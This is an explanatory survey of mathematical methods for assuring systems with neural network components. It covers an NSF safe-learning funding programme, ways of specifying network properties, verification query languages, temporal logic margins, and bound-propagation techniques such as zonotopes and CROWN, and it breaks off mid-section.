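# Mathematical methods for assuring systems with learned components

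## What the funder asked for, and the basic ideas

A learning-enabled system has at least one part that acquired its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Such a part is called a learned component and is usually a neural network. Examples of these systems include a car that reads the road through a camera and a power grid with a controller that learned from past demand. Engineers have mostly judged learned components by their accuracy on a fixed set of test examples, which is weak evidence about situations the set leaves out. Mathematical assurance aims to provide stronger evidence through an argument, with its assumptions stated, that the system meets a specification. A specification states precisely what the system must do and under what conditions.

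In February 2023 the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic computer science, invited proposals on the subject in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The call (NSF 23-562) offered 20 million dollars over two fiscal years, in grants of up to 1.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that works on risks from advanced AI among other causes, recommended a grant of 5 million dollars to the programme, and the Good Ventures foundation was the third partner. The two outside funders could observe the review of proposals but did not decide the awards. The call gives an explicitly open-ended list of mathematical techniques: probabilistic, statistical and logical reasoning, program analysis, semantics, synthesis, testing, simulation and verification.

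Every proposal had to state an end-to-end safety property in plain English. An end-to-end property describes the whole system (the car keeps its distance) rather than one component (the camera network labels its pictures correctly). Applicants also had to name the assumptions about the environment under which the property holds, offer a technique for establishing the extent to which it holds, and validate that technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and work with actual systems. The foundation returned without review any proposal for one of the larger grants that lacked an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

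The National Science Foundation said that guarantees covering all possible inputs to a learned component may be "difficult, if not impossible" to obtain, and that researchers will often have to rely instead on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic operating conditions. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. The examples below show how that exclusion affects which kinds of evidence make sense.

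The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists the 11 projects that received the first round of awards, totaling 10.9 million dollars, later in 2023. A team at UCLA and the University of Illinois works on formal verification. *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs* (Hsieh, 2025) describes the team's tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, which computes bounds on a network's output and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The tool won the international competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024, and part of the grant paid for extending it to functions other than ReLU networks (defined below).

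A second team, at Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta, planned to assess safety with both yes-or-no answers and numerical measures. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* sets out the plan, which uses small autonomous cars as the testbed. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, applies the method to a learned cruise control and computes the probability that the car follows too closely for several time steps in a row.

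Tianyi Zhang's project, from the 2024 round, relies on testing. He plans to search a very large space of traffic scenarios for ones that end in a collision, then diagnose and repair the module at fault. The abstract in CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* offers "empirical assurance", which is weaker than a proof but probably realistic for a vehicle with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control.

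### A neural network as a function

Once training has finished, a standard feedforward network is an ordinary mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns another list of numbers. It does so in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, and every layer but the last then passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, and the one most convenient for proofs, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

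ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. A network f with L layers is then

z₀ = x
zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ), for k = 1, …, L − 1
f(x) = W_L z_{L−1} + b_L

where training has fixed the weights W and the constants b. Each unit is either "on" (it passes its input through) or "off" (it outputs zero). Fix which units are on, and what remains is a linear function plus a constant. So the whole network is a patchwork of flat pieces, possibly as many as 2ⁿ of them for n units, and this is the main reason that exact analysis gets expensive.

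Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

Under the specification, y must be at most 2.5 for every allowed input. We have y = 2x₁ when both units are on, y = x₁ + x₂ when only h₁ is on, y = x₁ − x₂ when only h₂ is on, and y = 0 when both are off. None of these can exceed 2 when the inputs lie in [−1, 1], so the specification holds with a margin of 0.5.

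### Soundness, completeness and counterexamples

A verification tool cannot solve a network with thousands of units by inspection like this. One quick method is to bound each unit separately and add up the bounds. On the toy network, h₁ and h₂ can each reach 2, so this method gives a range of 0 to 4 for y. That range is an over-approximation, meaning a set that contains every behaviour that can occur and perhaps some that cannot. Values above 2 cannot occur here, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ only when x₂ = −1. The range still proves that y never exceeds 5, but it does not settle whether y meets the actual requirement of at most 2.5.

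A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that violates the specification. The shortcut is sound, because the true outputs always lie inside its range, but it is not complete. If the requirement were y at most 1.5, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would be a counterexample, because it gives y = 2. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once. Relying on a proof takes more trust, because it also means relying on the tool that produced it.

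Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A sound tool's usefulness depends on how many questions it settles and how fast. Completeness takes a lot of computation because, as explained above, the number of pieces can double with every unit.

Over-approximation also has a practical drawback. In February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania convened a workshop for the programme's investigators and other researchers. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), raises the concern that designers who over-approximate the worst case will build systems so cautious that they become less safe. A car that brakes hard for hazards that cannot occur is more likely to be hit from behind.

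### Four kinds of claim

People who say that a system "is safe" may mean very different things. We can illustrate the differences by tightening the toy requirement to y at most 1.9, which is false for some inputs.

The strongest claim is that a property is true for all inputs in a set. This claim fails for the full input range, and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is again the counterexample. If both ranges are reduced to [−0.9, 0.9], the largest possible output is 1.8, so the property holds for every input in them. A guarantee of this kind applies only to inputs in the set it was stated for.

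A property can also hold with a probability computed under a probabilistic model. Suppose the two inputs are independent and uniform over [−1, 1]. The region where y exceeds 1.9 has an area of 0.1025 out of a total of 4, so the requirement fails with a probability of about 2.6 per cent. If in practice both inputs stay within 0.5 of zero, the probability of failure is 0. If x₁ is stuck at 1, perhaps because a sensor has broken, the probability of failure is 1. Each calculation is exact, but its result is only as good as the assumption about where the inputs come from.

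A tester who has no such model but can sample real inputs can claim with stated confidence that a property is true. Suppose 300 independent draws produce no violation. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, this would happen less than one time in twenty, so the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. This method needs no formula for the distribution of inputs, but the samples must come from the same conditions that the system will meet in use. *Science of Safe AI* says that both probabilistic and statistical guarantees are brittle when those conditions shift.

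The weakest claim is that nobody has found a violation so far. Ten random tests of the toy network would miss the fault about 77 per cent of the time. A search that pushes y upwards would find it almost at once, which is why directed search is valuable for exposing faults. But if a directed search finds no violation, we cannot infer a failure rate from it, because the inputs it tried were not a random sample.

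By excluding attackers, the foundation made room for probabilistic and statistical evidence that would otherwise look weak. A proof over a set of inputs holds for every input in that set, no matter who picks it. But a failure probability of 2.6 per cent gives little assurance against an attacker, who will choose an input that causes a failure. The exclusion has been hard to maintain in practice. One of the four working groups at the 2025 workshop dealt with attacks and defences, and Hsieh lists attempts to trick language models past their safeguards among his team's subjects.

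A comparison in *StarV*, the Nebraska-Lincoln project's tool paper by Tran, Choi and colleagues, shows how much the answers for one network can differ. They used ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of small networks for preventing mid-air collisions between drones and other aircraft. For one network that violates its specification, the fastest yes-or-no tool took 1.6 seconds to reach a verdict and the slowest took nearly four hours. None of these tools measures how often the violation occurs. StarV, which models the uncertain inputs as a bell curve with its tails cut off, divided the possible outputs into 376,352 sets and found violations in 80,621 of them. After about 21 minutes, it estimated the probability of a violation at roughly 9 in a million. Ten million random samples produced four violations, which gives an estimate of 0.4 in a million.

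Those last two figures are inconsistent. A true rate of 9 in a million should have produced around 90 violations in the sample, and chance does not explain a shortfall that large. Either one of the calculations is wrong or the two procedures measured slightly different things. The case is a warning that a computed probability can contain numerical error as well as any error in the model. At either rate, a tester who stopped after ten thousand random samples would probably have seen no violations.

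### The listed techniques and what they assume

Some items on the foundation's list overlap. Verification often uses logical reasoning or program analysis, and simulation is a way of running tests. Semantics, the study of what a program or a formula means, is different because other methods need it before they can support any claim. "Synthesis" here means constructing a controller or a program from its specification. The CPS-VO page *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes another project in the programme, where the word means combining two styles of learning.

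| Technique | Kind of claim it yields | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | True for all inputs in a set, or a counterexample | The set covers the inputs that the system will meet, and the formulas describe the real network |
| Program analysis | True for all inputs in a set, or undecided when the bounds are too loose | As for logical reasoning |
| Verification | True for all inputs or states in a set; with a probabilistic model, a computed probability | The model of the system and its surroundings is accurate |
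| Synthesis | True for all states in a set, by construction or after a separate check | The specification is the right one, and the model of the surroundings is accurate |
| Probabilistic reasoning | True with a computed probability | The probability model of inputs and surroundings is right |
| Statistical reasoning | True with stated confidence, given samples | The samples represent the conditions of use |
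| Testing | No violation found so far | Somebody can tell a right output from a wrong one, and the tests resemble use |
| Simulation | No violation found so far; with random sampling, a statistical claim about the simulator | The simulator behaves like the world |
| Semantics | None by itself | The formal meaning matches what the code and hardware do |

The call also asks for monitoring during deployment, although monitoring is not on the list of techniques. A monitor checks the run in progress, so its verdict covers what has happened so far. According to *Science of Safe AI*, the particular difficulty of monitoring is that the true answer is usually unavailable at run time. For example, a program that monitors a camera network cannot compare the network's output with what is really on the road.

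Claims of different kinds are also hard to combine. Engineers who verify conventional software want to assume that each part always works correctly, and a network that works correctly 99.9 per cent of the time does not meet that assumption. A more basic problem is that formal verification needs a property stated mathematically, and many properties people care about, such as whether a picture contains a pedestrian, have no mathematical definition.

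## Writing down what a learned component must do

Programmers train a network when they have examples of a task but no rule for doing it. Without a rule, it is also hard to specify what the network must do. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that anyone who could state which grids of pixel brightnesses show a pedestrian could program the detector directly. Engineers instead have labelled data, which *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) treats as an implicit specification, in contrast to explicit ones such as traffic rules.

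Labelled data settles the right answer only for the examples in it, while a proof needs a formula that covers infinitely many inputs. Researchers therefore write formulas for weaker properties that any correct network ought to have. Most take this form:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

Here P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. In the toy example above, P was "both inputs lie in [−1, 1]" and Q was "y is at most 2.5".

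### The formulas in use

The most common formula is local robustness. Suppose a network gives each class a score, picks the class with the highest score, and picks class i for a particular photograph x₀. It is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class j ≠ i: f(x)ᵢ > f(x)ⱼ

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the formula allows all the pixels to change at once, each by up to ε. It relies only on the assumption that a small enough change in brightness never turns a pedestrian into something else, so nobody has to define a pedestrian.

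Robustness can be written as several different formulas, and a network can meet one but fail another, so we learn little from hearing that a network is "robust" unless we know which formula it meets. "Standard robustness" limits how far the output scores may move, and "Lipschitz robustness" requires the scores to move by at most a constant L times the change in the input. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with Lipschitz robustness as an extra training goal. The network met standard robustness on 100 per cent of the test pictures, kept the correct class on 34 per cent, and met Lipschitz robustness on none.

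Engineers can be more specific when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five measurements, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and choose among five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for the networks. One is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Written as a formula, this property consists of ranges for the five inputs and a comparison between output scores.

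Some requirements compare two runs of the same network. For example, a braking controller should never brake less because an obstacle is closer. This is a case of monotonicity:

for every x and x′: if x′ is at least x in one chosen input and equal to it in all others, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

The toy network is monotone in x₁, because raising x₁ never lowers either unit. It is not monotone in x₂, because raising x₂ from −1 to 0 while x₁ = 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. The counterexample has to be a pair of inputs, since neither output is wrong on its own. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) describes how an ordinary verifier can handle such properties. The method builds one larger network from two copies of the original, plus small networks that generate the pair of inputs and check the pair of outputs.

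Global robustness, another property of this type, requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. Taken literally, this requirement is nearly useless. A line from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog can be divided into steps shorter than ε, and no step may change the class, so the cat and the dog must get the same class. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that any two classes would need a strip between them where both answers are acceptable, and that ordinary training does not produce such strips. A more usable version, which Cordeiro and colleagues call confidence-based robustness, lets the class change near the boundary between classes.

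### Giving a query a definite meaning

To use a verifier, someone has to write the formula in a file. The file has a definite meaning only if its language has a grammar, which defines the well-formed queries, and a semantics, which assigns each of them exactly one mathematical question. The question also depends on the type of number, because a property can be true for real numbers but false for the rounded numbers a computer uses.

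The usual language is VNN-LIB. The network itself sits in a separate file, in a format called ONNX. Here is the toy requirement in VNN-LIB 2.0, without the line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line negates the requirement, because a query describes a counterexample. The verifier looks for inputs that make every assertion true. If none exist, the query is "unsatisfiable" and the requirement holds.

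Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list the faults of version 1.0 and the changes that address them:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | No formal one, so tools accepted incompatible variants | Formal grammar |
| Networks in a query | One, with one input array and one output array | Any number, each with several inputs and outputs |
| Two runs of one network | Only after merging two copies into one file | A declaration that two networks are equal |
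| Same structure, different weights (after retraining, for example) | Only after merging | A declaration that two networks share a structure |
| Values inside the network | Not available | Available by name |
| Number types | Unstated | Stated for every input and output |
| Semantics | None | Formal, with a version in the proof assistant Agda |

Merging copies produced a file that was not the one engineers would deploy, and the verifier could not reuse what it had worked out about one copy for the other. The number types matter because many verifiers reason about real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones. In version 2.0, whoever writes a query can still allow reasoning about real numbers, but must explicitly choose the type "real", as in the example above.

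The new semantics cannot by itself give a VNN-LIB query an exact meaning, because the query refers to an ONNX network and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues quote ONNX's entire description of convolution, a basic operation in image networks: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a list of what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function that each network computes. A query will have an exact meaning once somebody supplies these items for ONNX. A working group has been preparing a precise version of part of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date.

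Adoption has been quick. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered a construct they did not support. Accounts of version 1.0 differ, as might be expected of a language that never had a formal grammar. Ladner and colleagues count linear arithmetic among the things it lacked, whereas Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 keeps version 1.0's arithmetic operations.

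### Verification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that better languages for writing specifications are now as important to the field as faster algorithms. They start with robustness, a property that covers inputs outside any data set. A network therefore cannot learn it from data alone, and somebody has to write it down. In practice, people write it separately as a training objective, a query for a verifier, and a lemma in a proof about the surrounding software. Nothing ensures that these versions agree, and researchers have found mismatches even for simple robustness properties.

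In a comparison of eight existing tools on five features, including rigorous semantics, checkable proofs and support for training, no tool had all five. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which regularly wins the verification competition, had none. It is still a good verifier by the competition's measure, which is how many queries a tool can settle. The missing features affect whether the query matches what the engineer meant and whether the answer carries over to the system in use.

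One of the five features concerns what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Engineers think in metres and yes-or-no switches, but a network's inputs are usually numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A switch, for example, may be encoded as 0 or 1. Treating the two values as separate cases makes verification much slower, so people usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a meaningless counterexample in which the switch is at 0.97, a position the real switch can't take.

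The only language-level attempt to close this gap that Cordeiro and colleagues found is Vehicle, a specification language that some of them helped to create. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, demonstrate it on a simulated car in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide. A sensor measures the car's sideways position, and a small network reads the current measurement s and the previous one s′ and outputs a change u in sideways velocity. The network must satisfy this property:

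if s and s′ are both within 3.25 m of the centre line, then −1.25 < u + 2s − s′ < 1.25

The network receives positions rescaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1], so 3.25 becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625, and −3.25 becomes 0.09375. The engineer writes the property in metres and states the rescaling. Vehicle's compiler then produces two queries for the Marabou verifier, one of which contains the condition 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. A road engineer could check the original property but would have little chance of spotting a mistake in that condition. Vehicle also produces a training objective and a statement for use in Agda from the same text.

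Vehicle does not expand the properties that Marabou can check, so it rejects specifications with nonlinear constraints. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) used Vehicle on a drone's controller, but limitations in Marabou also restricted the study to checking robustness around the training points.

### Splitting a requirement between parts

The property of the car's network is useful only as a step towards a property of the car. Engineers often organise such steps as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract for a component is a pair (A, G), meaning that the component provides the guarantee G as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. Engineers establish a requirement on the whole system by showing that each part's assumptions follow from the other parts' guarantees or from stated facts about the environment, and that the guarantees together imply the requirement.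 They can then verify each part by a different method, and after retraining the network they only need to check that it still meets its contract.

Daggitt and colleagues divide the car's safety proof in much this way. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The expression 2s − s′ forecasts the car's next position if it keeps drifting at its present rate. The network is guaranteed to keep the forecast plus the correction within 1.25 of the centre. Sensor error can change the forecast by at most 0.75, because the error in s counts twice and the error in s′ counts once. Changes in wind speed add at most 1. The car is therefore never more than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre, which is the distance to the edge of the road.

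The network's guarantee holds only if the readings are within 3.25 metres, and that is certain only while the car is on the road. The proof avoids circularity by using induction over time steps. The car starts on the road, and if it has stayed on the road so far, it will still be there at the next step.

### Requirements over time

VNN-LIB has no way to express time, but a requirement on a vehicle usually covers a whole drive. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are comparisons such as "the gap is above 50 metres". These can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators such as "always" and "eventually", which each apply over a given time interval.

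STL gives each run a number as well as a verdict. This number, the margin, is positive if the requirement holds and negative if the run violates it. (A margin of exactly zero is a borderline case.) The rules are simple:

- "the gap d is above 50" has margin d − 50
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two margins, and "φ or ψ" the larger
- "not φ" has the margin of φ with its sign reversed
- "always φ" has the smallest margin that φ has during the interval, and "eventually φ" the largest.

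Suppose the gap between two cars must always stay above 50 metres, and four successive measurements are 62, 57, 53 and 55 metres. The margins are 12, 7, 3 and 5 metres, and the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these, 3 metres. The run would still meet the requirement if every measurement were wrong by less than 3 metres. If the last measurement had been 48 metres, the run's margin would have been −2 metres and it would have failed the requirement.

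The margin covers only the sampled moments, so the gap could have dipped below 50 metres between two measurements. If a requirement limits both the gap and the speed, which margin is smaller may depend on whether we measure speed in metres per second or kilometres per hour, so engineers have to choose a sensible scale for each quantity. The margin is still very useful for falsification, where a search program can try to reduce it, and for monitors that track it while a system runs.

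### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof can establish nothing of value. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and does the same for every slightly altered version of the photograph. The network then satisfies the earlier formula for local robustness at that photograph.

This case is easily fixed by putting the true label into the formula in place of the network's own answer. Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network provably gives the right label throughout the radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that at radius zero this is ordinary accuracy, so a misclassified image never counts as a success. Casadio and colleagues prefer to keep the network's own answer in the formula during training, because otherwise a network that is robust but wrong incurs a penalty meant for lack of robustness,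 but accuracy then needs a separate check.

Even with true labels, a formula is wrong if the changes it counts as small can alter the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a network that classifies handwritten digits. For 87 per cent of test images, the network had been proven to give the original image's correct label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. The researchers made changes within that limit that, according to human judges, turned one digit into another. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would ignore such changes. The network agreed with the judges on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program and only 12 per cent of those altered by hand.

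A smaller radius avoids some of these errors, but it also leaves out many changes that people would consider harmless. A distance measure that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, we could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples.

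The opposite problem is that the regions are too small to contain the inputs that the network will meet. Geng and colleagues found that regions around the training images in a collection of handwritten digits covered none of its test images. They propose using patterns inside the network instead. The pattern for a digit is a set of units that are on, and another set that are off, for most training images of that digit. A verifier then checks that every input with this pattern gets the right label. These patterns covered up to 84 per cent of the test images. But a loose pattern for the digit 0, which matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, also matched 20 images of other digits, while a stricter one matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit. The specification also comes from the network being checked, so a consistent mistake by the network could become part of it. Fijalkow (2019),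 in *Verification of Neural Networks*, suggests checking robustness on a large set of examples from a generative model. The result then depends on how well that model represents real inputs.

The objection has much less force against the ACAS Xu and car properties, because an engineer can read them and judge whether they matter. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not easily extend to vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness. If the car found its position with a camera and a second network, the assumption that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 would be a claim about perception. They point to statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors as a complement to their method. If such a guarantee replaced the assumption, the conclusion that the car stays on the road would also hold only with some probability.

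## Bounding a network's outputs by program analysis

Once a requirement is written as a formula, a verifier has to show that no allowed input breaks it. The quick method that put the toy network's output between 0 and 4 is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to prove facts about ordinary programs. An analyser runs the program on a set of inputs all at once. The exact set of values soon becomes too complicated to store, so after each step the analyser replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it.

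A family of such shapes is an abstract domain, and the rule that carries a shape through one step of the program is an abstract transformer. A transformer is sound if its result contains every value that the step could produce from a value in the preceding shape (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*). If every transformer is sound, the final shape over-approximates the network's outputs. The property holds if that shape lies inside the set of permitted outputs, and otherwise the analysis is inconclusive.

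Feedforward networks suit program analysis well because they have no loops and just two kinds of step, weighted sums (affine steps) and ReLUs.

### The toy network in three domains

The toy network's two ReLUs take the inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The requirement is again that y = h₁ + h₂ is at most 2.5, and the true maximum is 2.

The quick method used the interval domain, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each quantity: [−2, 2] for z₁ and z₂, [0, 2] for h₁ and h₂, and [0, 4] for y. Only the range for y is too wide, because the intervals do not record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same two inputs.

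Zonotopes do keep such a record. A zonotope expresses every quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared "noise symbols", each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Here the inputs themselves can be the first two symbols, e₁ and e₂, so that

z₁ = e₁ + e₂
z₂ = e₁ − e₂

Affine steps are exact in this domain, since a weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind. ReLUs cause trouble when they are unstable, meaning that their input can be either positive or negative. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes that a zonotope cannot represent an unstable ReLU exactly. Over [−2, 2], however, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. The analyser takes the line halfway between these two and adds a new noise symbol to cover the error:

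h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2
h₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2
y = h₁ + h₂ = 1 + e₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2

The symbol e₂ has cancelled. The remaining terms can move y by at most 2 in either direction, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper limit is tighter than the interval one. The lower limit is looser because the line z/2 is negative whenever z is, even though a sum of ReLUs can never be negative.

Linear relaxation avoids this by allowing the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. For the toy network we can use

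0 ≤ h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2
0 ≤ h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2

Adding the upper lines gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this simplifies to y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y is at most 3. The range for y is now [0, 3]. The remaining error comes from the gap between each ReLU and its upper line. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, but their upper lines allow 1.5 each.

None of the three domains proves that y is at most 2.5, although it is true.

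### DeepPoly and CROWN

Two very similar algorithms apply linear relaxation to networks of any depth. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly.

Both need a range [l, u] for the input z of every ReLU. The unit is always on if l is at least 0 and always off if u is at most 0. Otherwise it is unstable, and its output lies between two lines:

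αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The algorithm finds the ranges layer by layer, starting nearest the input. To get an upper bound for a unit deeper in the network, it works backwards:

1. Write the unit's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line. (A lower bound needs the reverse.)
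3. Rewrite the result in terms of the layer before, and repeat step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value this expression can take over the allowed inputs.

The last step is to maximize a·x + b over the allowed inputs. If each of the d inputs can move by up to ε from a point x₀, the maximum is a·x₀ + b + ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for other ways of measuring distance.

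Substituting all the way back to the input can tighten the bound because terms cancel. If we had stopped one layer early on the toy network and put z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 2 into (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, we would have got 4, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic.

The best lower slope α depends on the property being proved. With the same slope for both toy units, the lower bound is y ≥ 2αx₁, which can be as low as −2α. A slope of 0 gives the best lower limit for y, and a slope of 1/2 gives the zonotope's −1. But to prove that y is never less than x₁, a slope of 1/2 works, because the bound becomes y ≥ x₁, while slopes of 0 and 1 both fail. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a program can adjust the slopes to tighten the bound without risking a false proof. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*,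 describe how alpha-beta-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, the same kind of method that trains networks. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to this optimisation.

CROWN handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid as well as ReLUs, and a later section covers bounds for the transformers in language models.

### Cost and depth

The table gives rough costs for a network with n units in every layer, along with the ranges from the toy example.

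| Domain | Stored for each unit | Multiplications at layer k | Toy range for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers | About n² | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | One coefficient per noise symbol | About n² times the number of noise symbols | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | Two linear functions | About k × n³ | 0 to 3 |

Linear bounds are slow to compute because the bounds for all n units of a layer have to be traced back through every earlier layer, and each step requires multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The total computation grows with the square of the network's depth. Zonotopes can become nearly as slow, since every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol that has to be tracked through all later layers, but in practice they are often much faster. On one task with handwritten digits, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found DeepPoly about 8 times slower than DeepZ,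 a zonotope analysis, and 9.5 times slower than intervals.

Errors also grow with depth, and for intervals they can grow exponentially. Suppose a network repeats the toy example's affine step, which replaces a pair of numbers with their sum and difference. After two steps the pair is (2x₁, 2x₂), so each number lies in [−2, 2], but interval analysis gives [−4, 4]. After ten steps the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true ranges.

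Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact on affine steps, but they introduce errors at unstable ReLUs, where the upper line overshoots by up to −lu/(u − l). This gap is 1 for the range [−2, 2] and doubles if the range doubles, so a loose range in one layer produces looser lines in the next. Errors can also make a stable unit look unstable. If we add a unit ReLU(y − 2.5) to the toy network, it is always off, but the analysis only gives an upper bound of 3 on y, so it must pass a possible output of up to 0.5 to later layers. Training can reduce these errors by favouring networks with tight bounds, as the section on synthesis discusses.

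### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes will not bring the toy network's upper bound below 3. For one unstable ReLU with input range [−2, 2], consider the triangle formed by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 2)/2

This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. When x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, both units are inside their triangles and y is 3, but no run of the network produces these values. Any method that encloses each ReLU in its own convex region, using only that ReLU's input and output, has to allow this point.

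*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to a large class of verifiers, including DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. Some verifiers in the class work with the problem's dual, a related optimisation problem whose solutions also give valid bounds. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLUs and many other activation functions the best dual bound equals the best direct one, so using the dual does not avoid the limit.

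A theoretical limit might not matter if existing tools were still far from it, so the same researchers spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation for networks that classify digits and small colour photographs. For each image, they looked for the largest radius within which they could prove that no change fools the network. With the optimal relaxation, they proved only slightly larger radii than with an existing method that needs much less computation. The smallest changes an attack program found that fooled the networks were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven radii.

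An attack can miss small changes that would fool the network, so these ratios may overstate the gap. But Salman and colleagues also measured the share of images on which a network can be fooled, in some cases with an exact solver, and the optimal relaxation did little to close that gap either. This is good evidence that the relaxation itself was the main limit for those networks, and that faster algorithms of the same kind would not have helped much.

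### Getting past the barrier

One way past it is to constrain several units together. In the toy network the two separate upper lines add up to h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. But the following tighter constraint also holds for every allowed input:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1

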